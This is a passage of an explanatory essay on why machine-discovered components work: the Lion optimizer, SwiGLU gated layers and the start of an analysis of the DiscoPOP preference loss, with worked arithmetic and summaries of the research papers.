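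The team found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor when training language models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. The small advantage in the table's last row comes from benchmark tasks, which the team considers arguably less reliable than perplexity. Lion also works best with large batches (many training examples per step). ViT-B/16 did best with batches of 256 under AdamW and 4,096 under Lion. Lion still performed well with batches of 64, but the team expected it to have no advantage with smaller ones.

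*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists three attractions of Lion: it is simple, it can save memory, and it has performed well in several settings. An engineer could reasonably adopt it for these reasons alone, without knowing why it works.

### The first explanation: useful noise

Xiangning Chen and colleagues' explanation is that taking the sign adds noise to the updates. Noise can act as regularization, keeping a network from fitting its training examples too closely and so helping it with new ones.

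Their evidence comes from comparing two ViT-B/16 networks, one trained with Lion and the other with AdamW. The Lion network had a higher training loss (0.75 against 0.61) but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. The team then added random noise to the finished weights a thousand times and averaged the loss, which rose to 3.74 for the AdamW network but only to 1.37 for the Lion network. This suggests that Lion had found a flatter region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Researchers often associate such regions with better performance on new data.

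The explanation also fits the smaller gain under strong image distortion, because distortion already regularizes the network and leaves less for the optimizer to add. But anything that stops a network from fitting its training data tightly, such as a limit on the size of the weights, could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to add noise of similar size to AdamW's updates and see whether accuracy rises, but the team doesn't report one.

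The earlier example of a gradient that flips between 0.2 and −0.2 at every step shows this noise. AdamW's update shrinks, but Lion's stays at full size, so with Lion the weight keeps jumping back and forth.

*DA-Lion* (2026) treats this behavior as a defect to repair. It concerns networks that store a video in their weights, where the goal is to fit the data closely. The modified optimizer takes a sign step for a weight only if the new gradient points the same way as the running average. Otherwise it uses an update that keeps the gradient's size. The share of weights for which the two directions agree falls from nearly all at the start to a little under half by the end. If noise from the sign is useful in classification and harmful in video storage, the first explanation covers at best some of the tasks people use Lion for.

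### A limit on every weight

In October 2023, eight months after Lion appeared, Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin gave a very different account in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. They showed that Lion minimizes the loss subject to a constraint that nobody had written into it: every weight must stay between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

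The limit follows from two lines of the program. Call the learning rate *r* and the output of the sign function *s*, which is 1 or −1. One step changes a weight *w* to

new *w* = *w* − *r*(*s* + λ*w*) = (1 − *r*λ)*w* − *rs*

The sign term always moves the weight by *r*, while weight decay pulls it towards zero by *r*λ|*w*|, which grows with the size of the weight. The two are equal when |*w*| = 1/λ, and decay is stronger when |*w*| is larger than that.

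Take λ = 10, so that the limit is 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.01, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.9 and adds or subtracts 0.01. Suppose the sign pushes upwards at every step:

| Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.0595 | 0.1 |

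Even in this worst case, a weight outside the limit loses at least a tenth of its excess per step, and a weight inside the limit stays there. More generally, if *r*λ is less than 1, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − *r*λ. Lizhang Chen and colleagues observed this when training an image classifier. With λ = 10, all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps, whereas with λ = 0 they kept growing.

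The argument uses only one fact about the gradient, that Lion reduces it to a sign, so the weights would stay within the limit even if the signs were random. Showing that Lion also lowers the loss within that limit requires a separate proof.

### What the Lyapunov function proves

The difficulty is that the loss can rise temporarily under Lion, because the running average may carry a weight past the best value. A swinging pendulum raises a similar problem. Its height goes up and down, but friction makes its total energy fall, and so it must come to rest. A quantity that never increases as a process runs is called a Lyapunov function, and Lizhang Chen and colleagues found one for Lion. They worked backwards from known inequalities, "with some guesswork". For a single weight inside the limit it has the form

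*H* = loss(*w*) + *c*(|*p*| − λ*wp*)

Here *p* is the running average of the downhill direction, which is minus the gradient, and *c* is a non-negative constant. Inside the limit, λ*w* lies between −1 and 1, so the part in brackets is never negative. For example, with λ = 10, *w* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.2, it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The bracketed part is zero if *p* is zero, or if the weight has reached the limit *p* is pushing it towards.

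The proof shows that *H* keeps falling until Lion reaches a resting point. At a resting point, each weight either has a zero gradient or is at the limit, where the loss could fall further only if the weight moved past it. This holds exactly for infinitely small steps and exact gradients. For steps of a fixed size, a second theorem guarantees that Lion gets close to such a point, with an error that depends on the step size. Neither theorem guarantees the lowest loss within the limit, since a resting point can be a poor local solution.

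This account passes part of the five-step test from the previous section because it predicts the effect of changing λ. On the loss (*w* − 1.5)², the best weight is 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the best weight. With λ = 1.5, the limit is about 0.67, so Lion should stop there with a loss of about 0.69. The final loss should start to rise once λ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Lizhang Chen and colleagues tested a version of this loss with two weights and found that the final loss began to rise at roughly that point.

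The theory also covers replacements for the sign function. For example, dividing the blended gradient by its overall length should confine the weights to a ball instead of a box. The group tested several replacements on the small problem, and this one on large networks too. The weights stayed within the predicted limits each time.

Lion has a derivation of sorts from a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimizing a function inside a bounded region. At each step, the method finds the point of the region where the function would be lowest if its slope were the same everywhere, and moves a fraction of the way there. For one weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, that point is always an end of the interval, −*s*/λ. Moving a fraction *r*λ of the way gives (1 − *r*λ)*w* − *rs*, which is exactly Lion's step. *Lions and Muons* (2025) proves the full correspondence, including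 the running averages. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies the Texas group's theory to Muon, a human-designed optimizer for weight matrices.

Someone who had a reason to keep every weight within fixed bounds could therefore have written down most of Lion without a search.

### How fast Lion converges

Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, bounded how quickly Lion converges when gradients are noisy. They assumed that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights and that the noise averages zero and has finite variance. With suitable settings, the average distance from a resting point is at most proportional to √*d* / *K*^(1/4), where *d* is the number of weights and *K* the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed distance takes 16 times as many steps.

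Lion's dependence on *K* is the best any optimizer can guarantee under these assumptions. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses neither signs nor averages of squares, has the same dependence. The shared rate therefore cannot explain why Lion reached lower losses than plain stochastic gradient descent in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

### Does the limit make networks better?

Knowing which problem Lion solves would explain its success if solving that problem produced better networks. Lizhang Chen and colleagues say only that a tight limit may improve generalization and stability at some cost in training loss. Xiangning Chen and colleagues list all the settings used in the original experiments, so a rough check is possible.

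The language model of 7.5 billion weights had a λ of 0.01, so the limit was 100. Training on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3 million takes 100,000 steps, and the learning rate was at most 0.0001. The sign could therefore move a weight by at most 10 over the whole run, and no weight could get near the limit. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that if *r*λ is at most 1/(2*K*) and the weights start within half the limit, none gets beyond three quarters of it. In this run *r*λ was at most 0.000001, below the threshold of 0.000005. Lion was in effect minimizing the ordinary loss, and its perplexity was the same as Adafactor's.

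The limit was much tighter for the vision transformers. With λ = 10, ViT-B/16 had to keep its weights within ±0.1, and training was long enough for weights to reach that limit. Lion's gains were also in vision, but they were not larger under the tighter limit. Lion beat AdamW by 1.96 points with λ = 1 and a limit of ±1, and by 0.65 points with λ = 10 and a limit of ±0.1. Only the second setting used strong image distortion, so this comparison can't show whether the limit caused the gains.

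Better evidence comes from runs in which Lion outperformed AdamW without weight decay. The limit 1/λ is infinite in those runs, so the constraint cannot have produced the gains. The listed settings use no weight decay for the models trained on PG-19, a collection of books, where Lion matched AdamW in about half the steps for a model of 731 million weights. They also use none for the fine-tuning of T5, a family of language models, where Lion had the higher average score at all three sizes.

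Three of the four members of the Texas group have since helped remove the limit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, apply decay to a weight only when the optimizer is already moving that weight towards zero. A weight that the optimizer is moving away from zero can then grow past 1/λ, so the modified optimizer minimizes the original loss without a constraint. The change works with AdamW, Lion and Muon. It improved final loss and accuracy in language-model training and ImageNet classification, on models with millions to billions of weights. If the constraint were the main source of Lion's success, removing it should have made results worse.

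Lizhang Chen and colleagues compared the box-shaped limit that the sign function places on the weights with rounder limits. The box gave the best results for a vision transformer and for GPT-2, a small language model, but the order was reversed for ResNet-50. Their theory correctly predicted the limits on the weights in every case they checked, but it did not predict which shape would train the best network. They suspect that the box suits transformers because the original search used transformers to score its candidates. That would explain why the search selected the sign function, but not why the sign function works well for transformers.

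They also write that the reasons a random search found a rule with such a rich theory "remain elusive". It might be a coincidence, or the functions available to the search might have made such rules likely.

### Why 0.9 and 0.99?

Lion uses one constant to blend the new gradient into the update and another to store it in the running average. When Xiangning Chen and colleagues set both constants to the same value, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 80.77% to 79.54% (with 0.9) or 79.90% (with 0.99), both below AdamW's 80.12%.

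Lizhang Chen and colleagues explain part of this. With two different constants, the newest gradient counts for much more than it would in an ordinary running average. This resembles Nesterov momentum, a classic technique that provably speeds up training on some simple problems. The resemblance accounts for a second constant that is larger than the first, but not for the particular values. Those have varied a great deal, as a calculation from the various settings shows:

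| Version of Lion | Constants | Memory in steps | Weight of the newest gradient relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw program from the search | 0.9 and 0.9982 | 560 | 62 |
| Program after clean-up, as printed | 0.899 and 0.997 | 330 | 37 |
| Published default | 0.9 and 0.99 | 100 | 11 |
| Setting for language models | 0.95 and 0.98 | 50 | 2.6 |

The team tuned the values in the last row by experiment and observed that a shorter memory made training more stable. From the values found by the search to those used for language models, the memory shrank by a factor of eleven and the emphasis on the newest gradient by a factor of more than twenty. If Lion works across this whole range, its success does not depend on the exact constants that the search found. An explanation should also account for how the best values depend on the task, if they do.

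In the version of the convergence theory that Dong and colleagues recommend, the ideal memory grows with the noise in the gradients and with the square root of the number of steps. This is at least consistent with the table, since the proxy tasks used very small batches, which make gradients noisy, and the large language models used very large ones. But the formula requires quantities that nobody knows for a real network, such as the greatest rate at which its gradient can change.

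More seriously, the formula sets the two constants equal, which turns Lion into the version that did worse than AdamW. The theorem allows them to differ, but its guarantee then gets weaker. One of its main terms is proportional to (2*c*₁ + *c*₂)/√*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are proportional to the distances of the two constants from 1. Lion's defaults are 0.1 and 0.01 away from 1, so *c*₁ is ten times *c*₂. For the same *c*₂, that makes the term seven times larger than with equal constants. This does not contradict the experiments, because a guarantee is only an upper limit on how badly the optimizer can do. But anyone who had chosen the constants by minimizing this bound would have missed the difference between them that made Lion better than AdamW.

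### Rare, very large gradients

*Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) describes Lion's foundations as fully understood only since the recent work on the constraint and the convergence rates. But in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) write that a theoretical understanding of why sign-based optimizers beat AdamW "remains elusive". Both can be true, because a proof that Lion converges does not explain why it would do better than another optimizer that also works.

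Yu and colleagues look for an explanation in the noise of language-model gradients. A few words are very common and most are rare, which occasionally produces gradients far larger than the rest. Statisticians call such noise heavy-tailed. Its variance may be infinite, in which case the usual convergence proofs don't apply.

AdamW and Lion respond differently to an outlier gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 0.01, except for a single value of −10. With AdamW, the outlier moves the weight the wrong way for about 44 steps. It also inflates the average of squared gradients, which has a memory of 1,000 steps, so the updates then shrink to about 3% of their normal size and take about 5,800 steps to recover to half of it. Lion keeps no average of squared gradients. The outlier dominates its running average of gradients for about 220 steps, during which the weight moves the wrong way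 at normal speed. After that, the weight moves as it did before the outlier.

The *clip* line, which the search found and people removed, would have helped further. In a network with only this weight and a clipping limit of 1, it would have clipped the outlier to −1, and Lion would have taken only one step in the wrong direction.

Yu and colleagues prove that Lion converges under heavy-tailed noise, with a slower guaranteed rate for heavier tails. They describe the tails with a number *p* between 1 and 2, which is lower when the tails are heavier. Over *T* steps, the guaranteed distance from a resting point shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^((*p* − 1)/(3*p* − 2)). At *p* = 2, where the variance is finite, this is the familiar fourth-root rate, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many steps. At *p* = 1.5 it takes 32 times as many. They also trained GPT-2 models and found gradient noise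 that fits their assumptions.

This is closer to an explanation of Lion's success than the constraint is, because it is based on a property of the data and a reason the sign function copes with it. It also leads to a testable prediction that Lion's advantage should shrink where gradients are better behaved. But Lion's convergence guarantee under this kind of noise doesn't show that it is faster than AdamW. According to Yu and colleagues, nobody has a rigorous convergence theory under such noise for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds. Other researchers have proved that Adam can converge poorly when the noise is heavy-tailed, but that clipping the gradients fixes the problem. Since engineers commonly clip gradients when they train language models, the fair comparison is between Lion and AdamW with clipping.

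The evidence for this prediction is also mixed. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which sign-based optimizers, including Muon, have their greatest advantage on language models and a smaller one on images, where the noise is milder. The original experiments on Lion support this only for small language models, such as those trained on PG-19. Lion's advantage in perplexity disappeared in models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, even though rare words are just as rare in the training text of a large model. One of Lion's clearest gains over AdamW was also on photographs.

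## Why do gated layers such as SwiGLU work?

SwiGLU is a neural network layer that can be written in two lines of code, and it is much more widely used than Lion. Only half of it came from an automated search. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a researcher at Google, combined that half by hand with an older idea and showed that the result improved a language model, but he offered no explanation. Two explanations followed in 2026, both concerning the older idea.

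### The half that came from search

An activation function turns one number into another, so a search can build candidates from very few parts. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, passed the input through simple functions such as a square or a sine and combined the results by operations such as adding or multiplying. They tried every combination when there were few, but when there were about a trillion, they used a neural network that proposed candidates and learned from their scores. A candidate's score was the accuracy of a small image classifier trained with it for 10,000 steps.

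The team called its best discovery Swish:

swish(*x*) = *x* · sigmoid(β*x*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is either fixed or trained. With β = 1, Swish turns 5 into 4.97 and −1 into −0.27. Its graph looks like that of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but has a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

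Someone could have assembled SwiGLU without an automated search, even though the survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish, which SwiGLU uses, as the first activation function to come from one. SwiGLU uses Swish with β = 1, and Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that this version is identical to a function that Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning.

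### The half that Shazeer added

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain feed-forward layers that process each token separately. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies the token's list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

A gated linear unit, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead computes two different products of *x* and multiplies them together, entry by entry. One product first goes through a sigmoid and acts as a gate. A gate value near 0 blocks the other product's entry, and a value near 1 lets it through. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. With Swish, the layer becomes SwiGLU:

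```
hidden = swish(x @ W) * (x @ V)
output = hidden @ W2
```

Here `@` multiplies by a matrix and `*` multiplies entry by entry. The layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same.

Shazeer trained a T5 language model with each type of layer to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity on new text, where lower is better:

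| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.648 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 (SwiGLU) |
| GELU, a similar human-designed function | 1.679 | 1.633 |

Without a gate, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU. SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.041, and a gate with no activation function achieved 0.029 of that. So about 70% of the improvement came from multiplying two matrix products together, and the discovered function accounts for at most the remaining 30%. Even that share is uncertain, because Shazeer did each long training run only once, and SwiGLU's results in four shorter runs had a standard deviation of 0.010. GELU also did as well as Swish.

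SwiGLU raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.76 to 74.56. Shazeer's only comment on why such layers work was "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

Engineers adopted SwiGLU anyway. In 2022 most large language models still used GELU, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). In that project's comparison, SwiGLU's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 42.95 against 42.79. The team chose GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly. They then found that most of the slowdown came from a layer width poorly suited to the GPUs, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated layer in modern language models and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Kimi K2, the trillion-weight model mentioned earlier, also uses it.

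Not all models use gated layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models, for example, use the square of ReLU without a separate gate. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) builds on their architecture.

### Parabolas instead of straight lines

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, explains the advantage of gating by the shapes that a layer can draw. Take a layer with a single input *x* and ReLU as its activation function. An ungated neuron computes *D* · ReLU(*Gx* + *g*), where the other letters are weights. Whenever *Gx* + *g* is positive, the neuron is active and its output is a straight line. A gated neuron multiplies this by a second factor, *Ux* + *u*. When it is active, its output is

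*D*(*Gx* + *g*)(*Ux* + *u*) = *D*(*GUx*² + (*Gu* + *gU*)*x* + *gu*)

For example, with *D* = 1, *G* = 2, *g* = −1, *U* = 3 and *u* = 1, the neuron outputs zero up to *x* = 0.5 and 6*x*² − *x* − 1 above that. The *x*² term appears only because the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on *x*.

A layer adds up many such neurons, which can switch on at different points. The ungated layer's output is a chain of straight segments, and the gated layer's is a chain of parabolas. Suppose the layer must approximate a smooth curve between 0 and 1, and *n* neurons divide this range into pieces of width *h* = 1/*n*. A straight segment can match the curve's height and general slope but not its bend, so the error is proportional to *h*². A parabola can also match the bend, so the remaining error comes from changes in the bend and is proportional to *h*³. Doubling the number of neurons should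 therefore divide the error by four without a gate and by eight with one.

Queiruga proves that suitable weights exist by setting them from left to right. Each new neuron switches on at the start of the next piece and leaves everything before it unchanged. In the ungated layer, each neuron has one free weight, which makes the line meet the curve at the end of the piece. A gated neuron has enough freedom to match the curve's bend as well.

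The proof also gives the size of the errors. If the curve's second and third derivatives are about 1, ten pieces leave a typical error of 0.0009 with straight lines and 0.00005 with parabolas. With twenty pieces, the errors fall to 0.0002 and 0.000006. A gated neuron in this example has five weights and an ungated one has three, but this difference only changes the errors by a constant factor.

To check the rates, Queiruga trained layers of 1 to 50 neurons on the curve 1/(1 + cos²(π*x*)), then tried problems with more inputs. The slope in the table is the exponent of the number of neurons, so −3 means that the error falls as 1/*n*³:

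| Problem | Inputs | Slope without gate | Slope with gate | Doubling the neurons divides the error by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curve above | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 | 4.4 and 8.5 |
| sin(4*x*) sin(4*y*) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 | 1.9 and 2.9 |
| Friedman 1, an artificial benchmark | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 | 1.5 and 2.0 |
| Airfoil noise measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 1.2 and 1.3 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 1.06 and 1.06 |

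The one-dimensional results match the theory closely. The theory also led to a new layer that multiplies three factors instead of two and so contains an *x*³ term. Queiruga expected a slope of about −4 but measured −3.55, which is still steeper than the gated layer's slope.

The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Queiruga expects the slope to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs, because covering a high-dimensional space with small pieces takes far more of them. Shazeer's T5 model had 768 inputs per feed-forward layer. If this scaling held exactly, the slopes would be −2/768 and −3/768, and doubling the neurons would cut the error by 0.18% without a gate and 0.27% with one. The real difference could be larger if the function the layer has to learn depends on only a few combinations of its inputs, but nobody can tell from the formula whether it is.

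Queiruga acknowledges several limits. The proof covers only shallow networks with one input, and the effect may not dominate in large models. The proof also requires the target function to be smooth, and the functions inside a language model may not be. Training may also fail to find the weights that the proof constructs.

### Is the square what helps?

Shazeer's results fit this explanation only partly. The gated layer without an activation function captured most of the improvement, and its neurons produce an *x*² but never switch on or off. With one input, any number of them add up to a single parabola, so extra neurons would not reduce the error and the 1/*n*³ proof doesn't apply. In a layer with 768 inputs, however, extra neurons can add new products of inputs, and stacked layers can build higher powers, so the multiplication may still help the model represent more functions.

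Near zero, ungated Swish is approximately *x*/2 + *x*²/4, so it also contains a square, and two such neurons can together approximate a small parabola. Yet it did no better than ReLU, which has only straight pieces, so an *x*² term alone is not enough to explain the benefit of gating.

Other researchers have tested whether the square matters for large inputs, where SwiGLU's output grows roughly as *x*² if both of its products grow with *x*. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) regard this growth as a defect because it produces extreme values. These can exceed the range of the low-precision numbers that companies use to save computing time, and training can then become unstable. Their replacement gate gives nearly the same output as Swish for an input of 1, but about 3.5 instead of 100 for an input of 100. In models with 26 to 368 million active weights, the loss curves for the two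 gates were almost identical. In a model with 124 billion weights in total, the replacement scored higher on 12 of 17 benchmarks.

In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) used a gate that rises to a peak at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back to zero. They trained three pairs of language models at each of two sizes. Loss with the new gate was 0.11% lower than with SwiGLU at 9 million weights and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

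They also altered the gates of already trained SwiGLU models, which gave the opposite impression. Removing the response to large positive inputs raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller model and by 0.96 in the larger one, whose original loss was 3.55. A trained SwiGLU model clearly depends on this part of the function, but a model trained without it learns to compensate. Ablating a trained network can therefore mislead researchers about which parts of a rule matter. To find out, they have to change the rule and train again.

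Both replacement gates still curve at small inputs and still multiply two products, so neither refutes Queiruga's argument. They rule out only the idea that SwiGLU needs its rapid growth at large inputs.

### How gating could speed up training

In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how fast a gated network learns. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example affects the network's output for another. For any example, the output changes at some rate as each weight changes. The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) multiplies each weight's rate for *x* by its rate for *x*′ and adds up the products. If the result is large, a training step that changes the output for *x*′ also changes the output for *x* a great deal.

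For *N* training examples, these values form an *N* × *N* matrix. In an extremely wide network the matrix barely changes during training, which makes the course of training easy to calculate. The errors on the *N* examples split into *N* patterns, the matrix's eigenvectors, and each pattern shrinks independently of the others:

new error = (1 − ηλ) × old error

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. This is the formula from the five-step test, with an eigenvalue in place of the curvature, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for every pattern.

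The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The first pattern disappears in one step, but the second shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If the eigenvalues were 10 and 1, a learning rate of 0.1 would halve the second pattern in about 7 steps. A lower condition number allows faster training.

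Lyu and colleagues calculate that a gate multiplies each entry of the kernel matrix by (*x* · *x*′)/*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs and *x* · *x*′ is the sum of the products of the two examples' corresponding inputs. They assume that the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The factor is then close to 1 for an example paired with itself, so gating barely changes the diagonal of the matrix. For two different examples the factor is typically about 1/√*d* in size, so gating shrinks the other entries.

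A matrix for two examples shows why this helps. If it has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so its condition number is 4. If *d* is 100, gating shrinks the 0.6 to about 0.06, which changes the eigenvalues to about 1.06 and 0.94 and lowers the condition number to about 1.13.

According to the paper's main theorem, gating lowers the condition number from order *N*/*d* to order *N*/*d*². The more explicit formulas in its appendix give order *N* without gating and order *N*/*d* with it, for wide networks. The two versions differ on the condition number without gating, but in both, gating lowers it by a factor of order *d*. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, the appendix's formulas give condition numbers of about 1,800 without gating and 17 with it.

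The theorem covers networks with two layers, ReLU gates and more training examples than inputs. It compares networks of the same width, so the gated one has more weights, although the width drops out of the final result. The calculation of training speed assumes plain gradient descent. Engineers usually train language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and may already correct some of the imbalance that gating removes.

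### Crossing loss curves

The theory also implies that, at the same learning rate, the ungated network should lead at first, because its largest eigenvalue is larger and the corresponding pattern disappears sooner. The gated network should overtake it once the slow patterns dominate the remaining error. Lyu and colleagues found such crossings in two-layer networks, both on random data and on images of handwritten digits. A higher learning rate reduced the ungated network's early lead, as the theory implies.

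In Shazeer's T5 results, SwiGLU was already ahead of ReLU by 0.053 after 65,536 steps and was still ahead by 0.041 after 524,288, so any crossing must have happened before step 65,536. The slight narrowing would fit a speed advantage that fades as the slower model catches up, but the change is close to the variation between runs.

Lyu and colleagues also measured the condition numbers of a vision transformer and of GPT-2, and gating lowered both. The effect therefore occurs beyond the two-layer case the theory covers, but these measurements don't show that it causes the better results.

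Finally, they compared the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. At equal training loss, gated and ungated versions had nearly the same gap in GPT-2 and in two types of image network, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, with no statistically significant difference. Switching the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW changed the gap much more than adding a gate did.

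They conclude that gating mainly accelerates optimization, but their measurements support only the weaker conclusion that gating helps networks fit the training data. A network can reach a lower training loss because it learns faster or because its layers can represent the target more accurately, and the generalization gap would look the same in both cases.

### Two explanations that do not compete

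Queiruga's explanation and Lyu and colleagues' can both be true of the same layer, because the first concerns the lowest error the layer could reach with ideal weights and the second concerns how quickly it gets there.

The two studies could hardly have contradicted each other, because each excludes the effect that the other examines. Queiruga trained the small networks with Newton's method to get as close as possible to the best weights, so slow learning has little effect on the measured slopes. The method uses curvature as well as gradients and is impractical for large models. Lyu and colleagues' theory concerns networks wide enough to fit every training example with or without a gate, so limited capacity doesn't affect their result. A real language model has limited width and stops training before its loss has settled, so it could benefit from both effects. Neither study shows how much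 each contributes.

Experiments that add higher powers don't settle this either. *Polynomial Composition Activations* (2024) tested activation functions built from several powers of their input and attributed their success to greater expressive capacity. But the models also converged faster as the highest power increased, so the better results could have come from faster learning.

A better experiment would give a network one of the two advantages at a time, which should take only small changes to ReLU. ReLU's output is never negative, so a training step that changes one output tends to push the outputs for all examples in the same direction. This shared component produces the very large top eigenvalue. A gate removes most of it, because at the start of training the second product is negative as often as it is positive.

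Subtracting about 0.4, the average ReLU output for standard normal inputs, from each ReLU output would also remove most of the shared component, but it would add no curvature and would change what the layer can represent only by a constant. Squared ReLU adds curvature, since it can produce parabolas, but its output is never negative, so the shared component remains.

Applying the two theories to all four layers gives these predictions, in which the rows for shifted and squared ReLU are new calculations under the same assumptions:

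| Layer | Error with *n* neurons and one input | Condition number with *N* examples |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1/*n*² | order *N* |
| ReLU minus 0.4 | 1/*n*² | order *N*/*d* |
| Squared ReLU | 1/*n*³ | order *N* |
| ReLU with a gate | 1/*n*³ | order *N*/*d* |

Researchers could train a separate language model with each of the four layers, keeping the total number of weights the same. If faster learning is the main benefit of gating, the shifted ReLU should recover most of the improvement and squared ReLU little of it. If the parabolas matter more, the results should be reversed.

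*Primer*, by So, Mańke, Shazeer and colleagues (2021), already contains half of this experiment. It ran an evolutionary search over transformer programs, and squared ReLU was the most effective change it found. The paper notes that squared ReLU is the same as a ReLU layer with a gate when the two products use the same matrix. In its language-modeling tests, squared ReLU did better than SwiGLU and the other gated layers. This favors the parabola explanation, since squared ReLU should have the same poor condition number as an ordinary ReLU layer. However, transformers normalize the numbers that pass between layers, which may remove some of the shared component and make the condition number matter less than in the two-layer theory.

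Researchers could also tell the explanations apart by training gated and ungated models of the same size until their losses stop falling. The ungated model should catch up if gating only speeds up learning. If gating lets the model represent more, a difference should remain, and it should grow with width if Queiruga's rates apply. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes, because small differences can change sign, as they did between Ge and colleagues' models with 9 and 30 million weights.

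## What does a discovered loss function leave unexplained?

DiscoPOP, a one-line loss function that a language model wrote in 2024, initially steers the model being trained towards the wrong answers, and its discoverers could only guess why it works anyway. A loss function defines the goal of training, so its purpose should be easier to see than that of an optimizer or a layer. Next-word prediction, for example, is also a one-line objective, but it needs little explanation.

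### Training on pairs of answers

After next-word training, developers usually train a chat model on human preferences. Each example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference, and measure how far training has shifted the probabilities of the two answers:

ρ = log(preferred answer's probability / its probability under the reference) − log(the same ratio for the rejected answer)

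If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so ρ is zero for every pair.

The usual loss, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where the constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference model. The loss falls steadily as ρ grows, so training always pushes the model towards the preferred answer. Its designers derived it from an assumption about how raters choose between answers.

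In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write replacements for DPO. They gave it several known losses with their scores and asked for a new one as code. If the code passed some basic checks, they used it to train a language model with 7 billion weights, which took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The model answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 the score and asked for the next loss. The team evaluated about 100 losses this way.

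DiscoPOP scored 7.916, sixth among the seven discovered losses the team lists. The best scored 7.978, and DPO scored 7.888. These differences mean little, because the official release, another model trained with the DPO loss, scored only 7.810. The team picked DiscoPOP for its results in further tests and for its "unconventional properties".

### A loss that rises in the middle

DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential one:

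loss = (1 − *s*) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + *s* · e^(−βρ), where *s* = sigmoid(βρ/0.05)

The search always used β = 0.05, so *s* was simply sigmoid(ρ). When ρ is well below zero, *s* is almost 0 and DiscoPOP is almost the same as DPO. When ρ is well above zero, the exponential takes over. Three inputs show what happens in between:

| ρ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO loss | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
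| −10 | 0.974 | −0.031 | 0.974 | −0.031 |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.039 | 0.693 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 0.607 | −0.030 | 0.474 | −0.019 |

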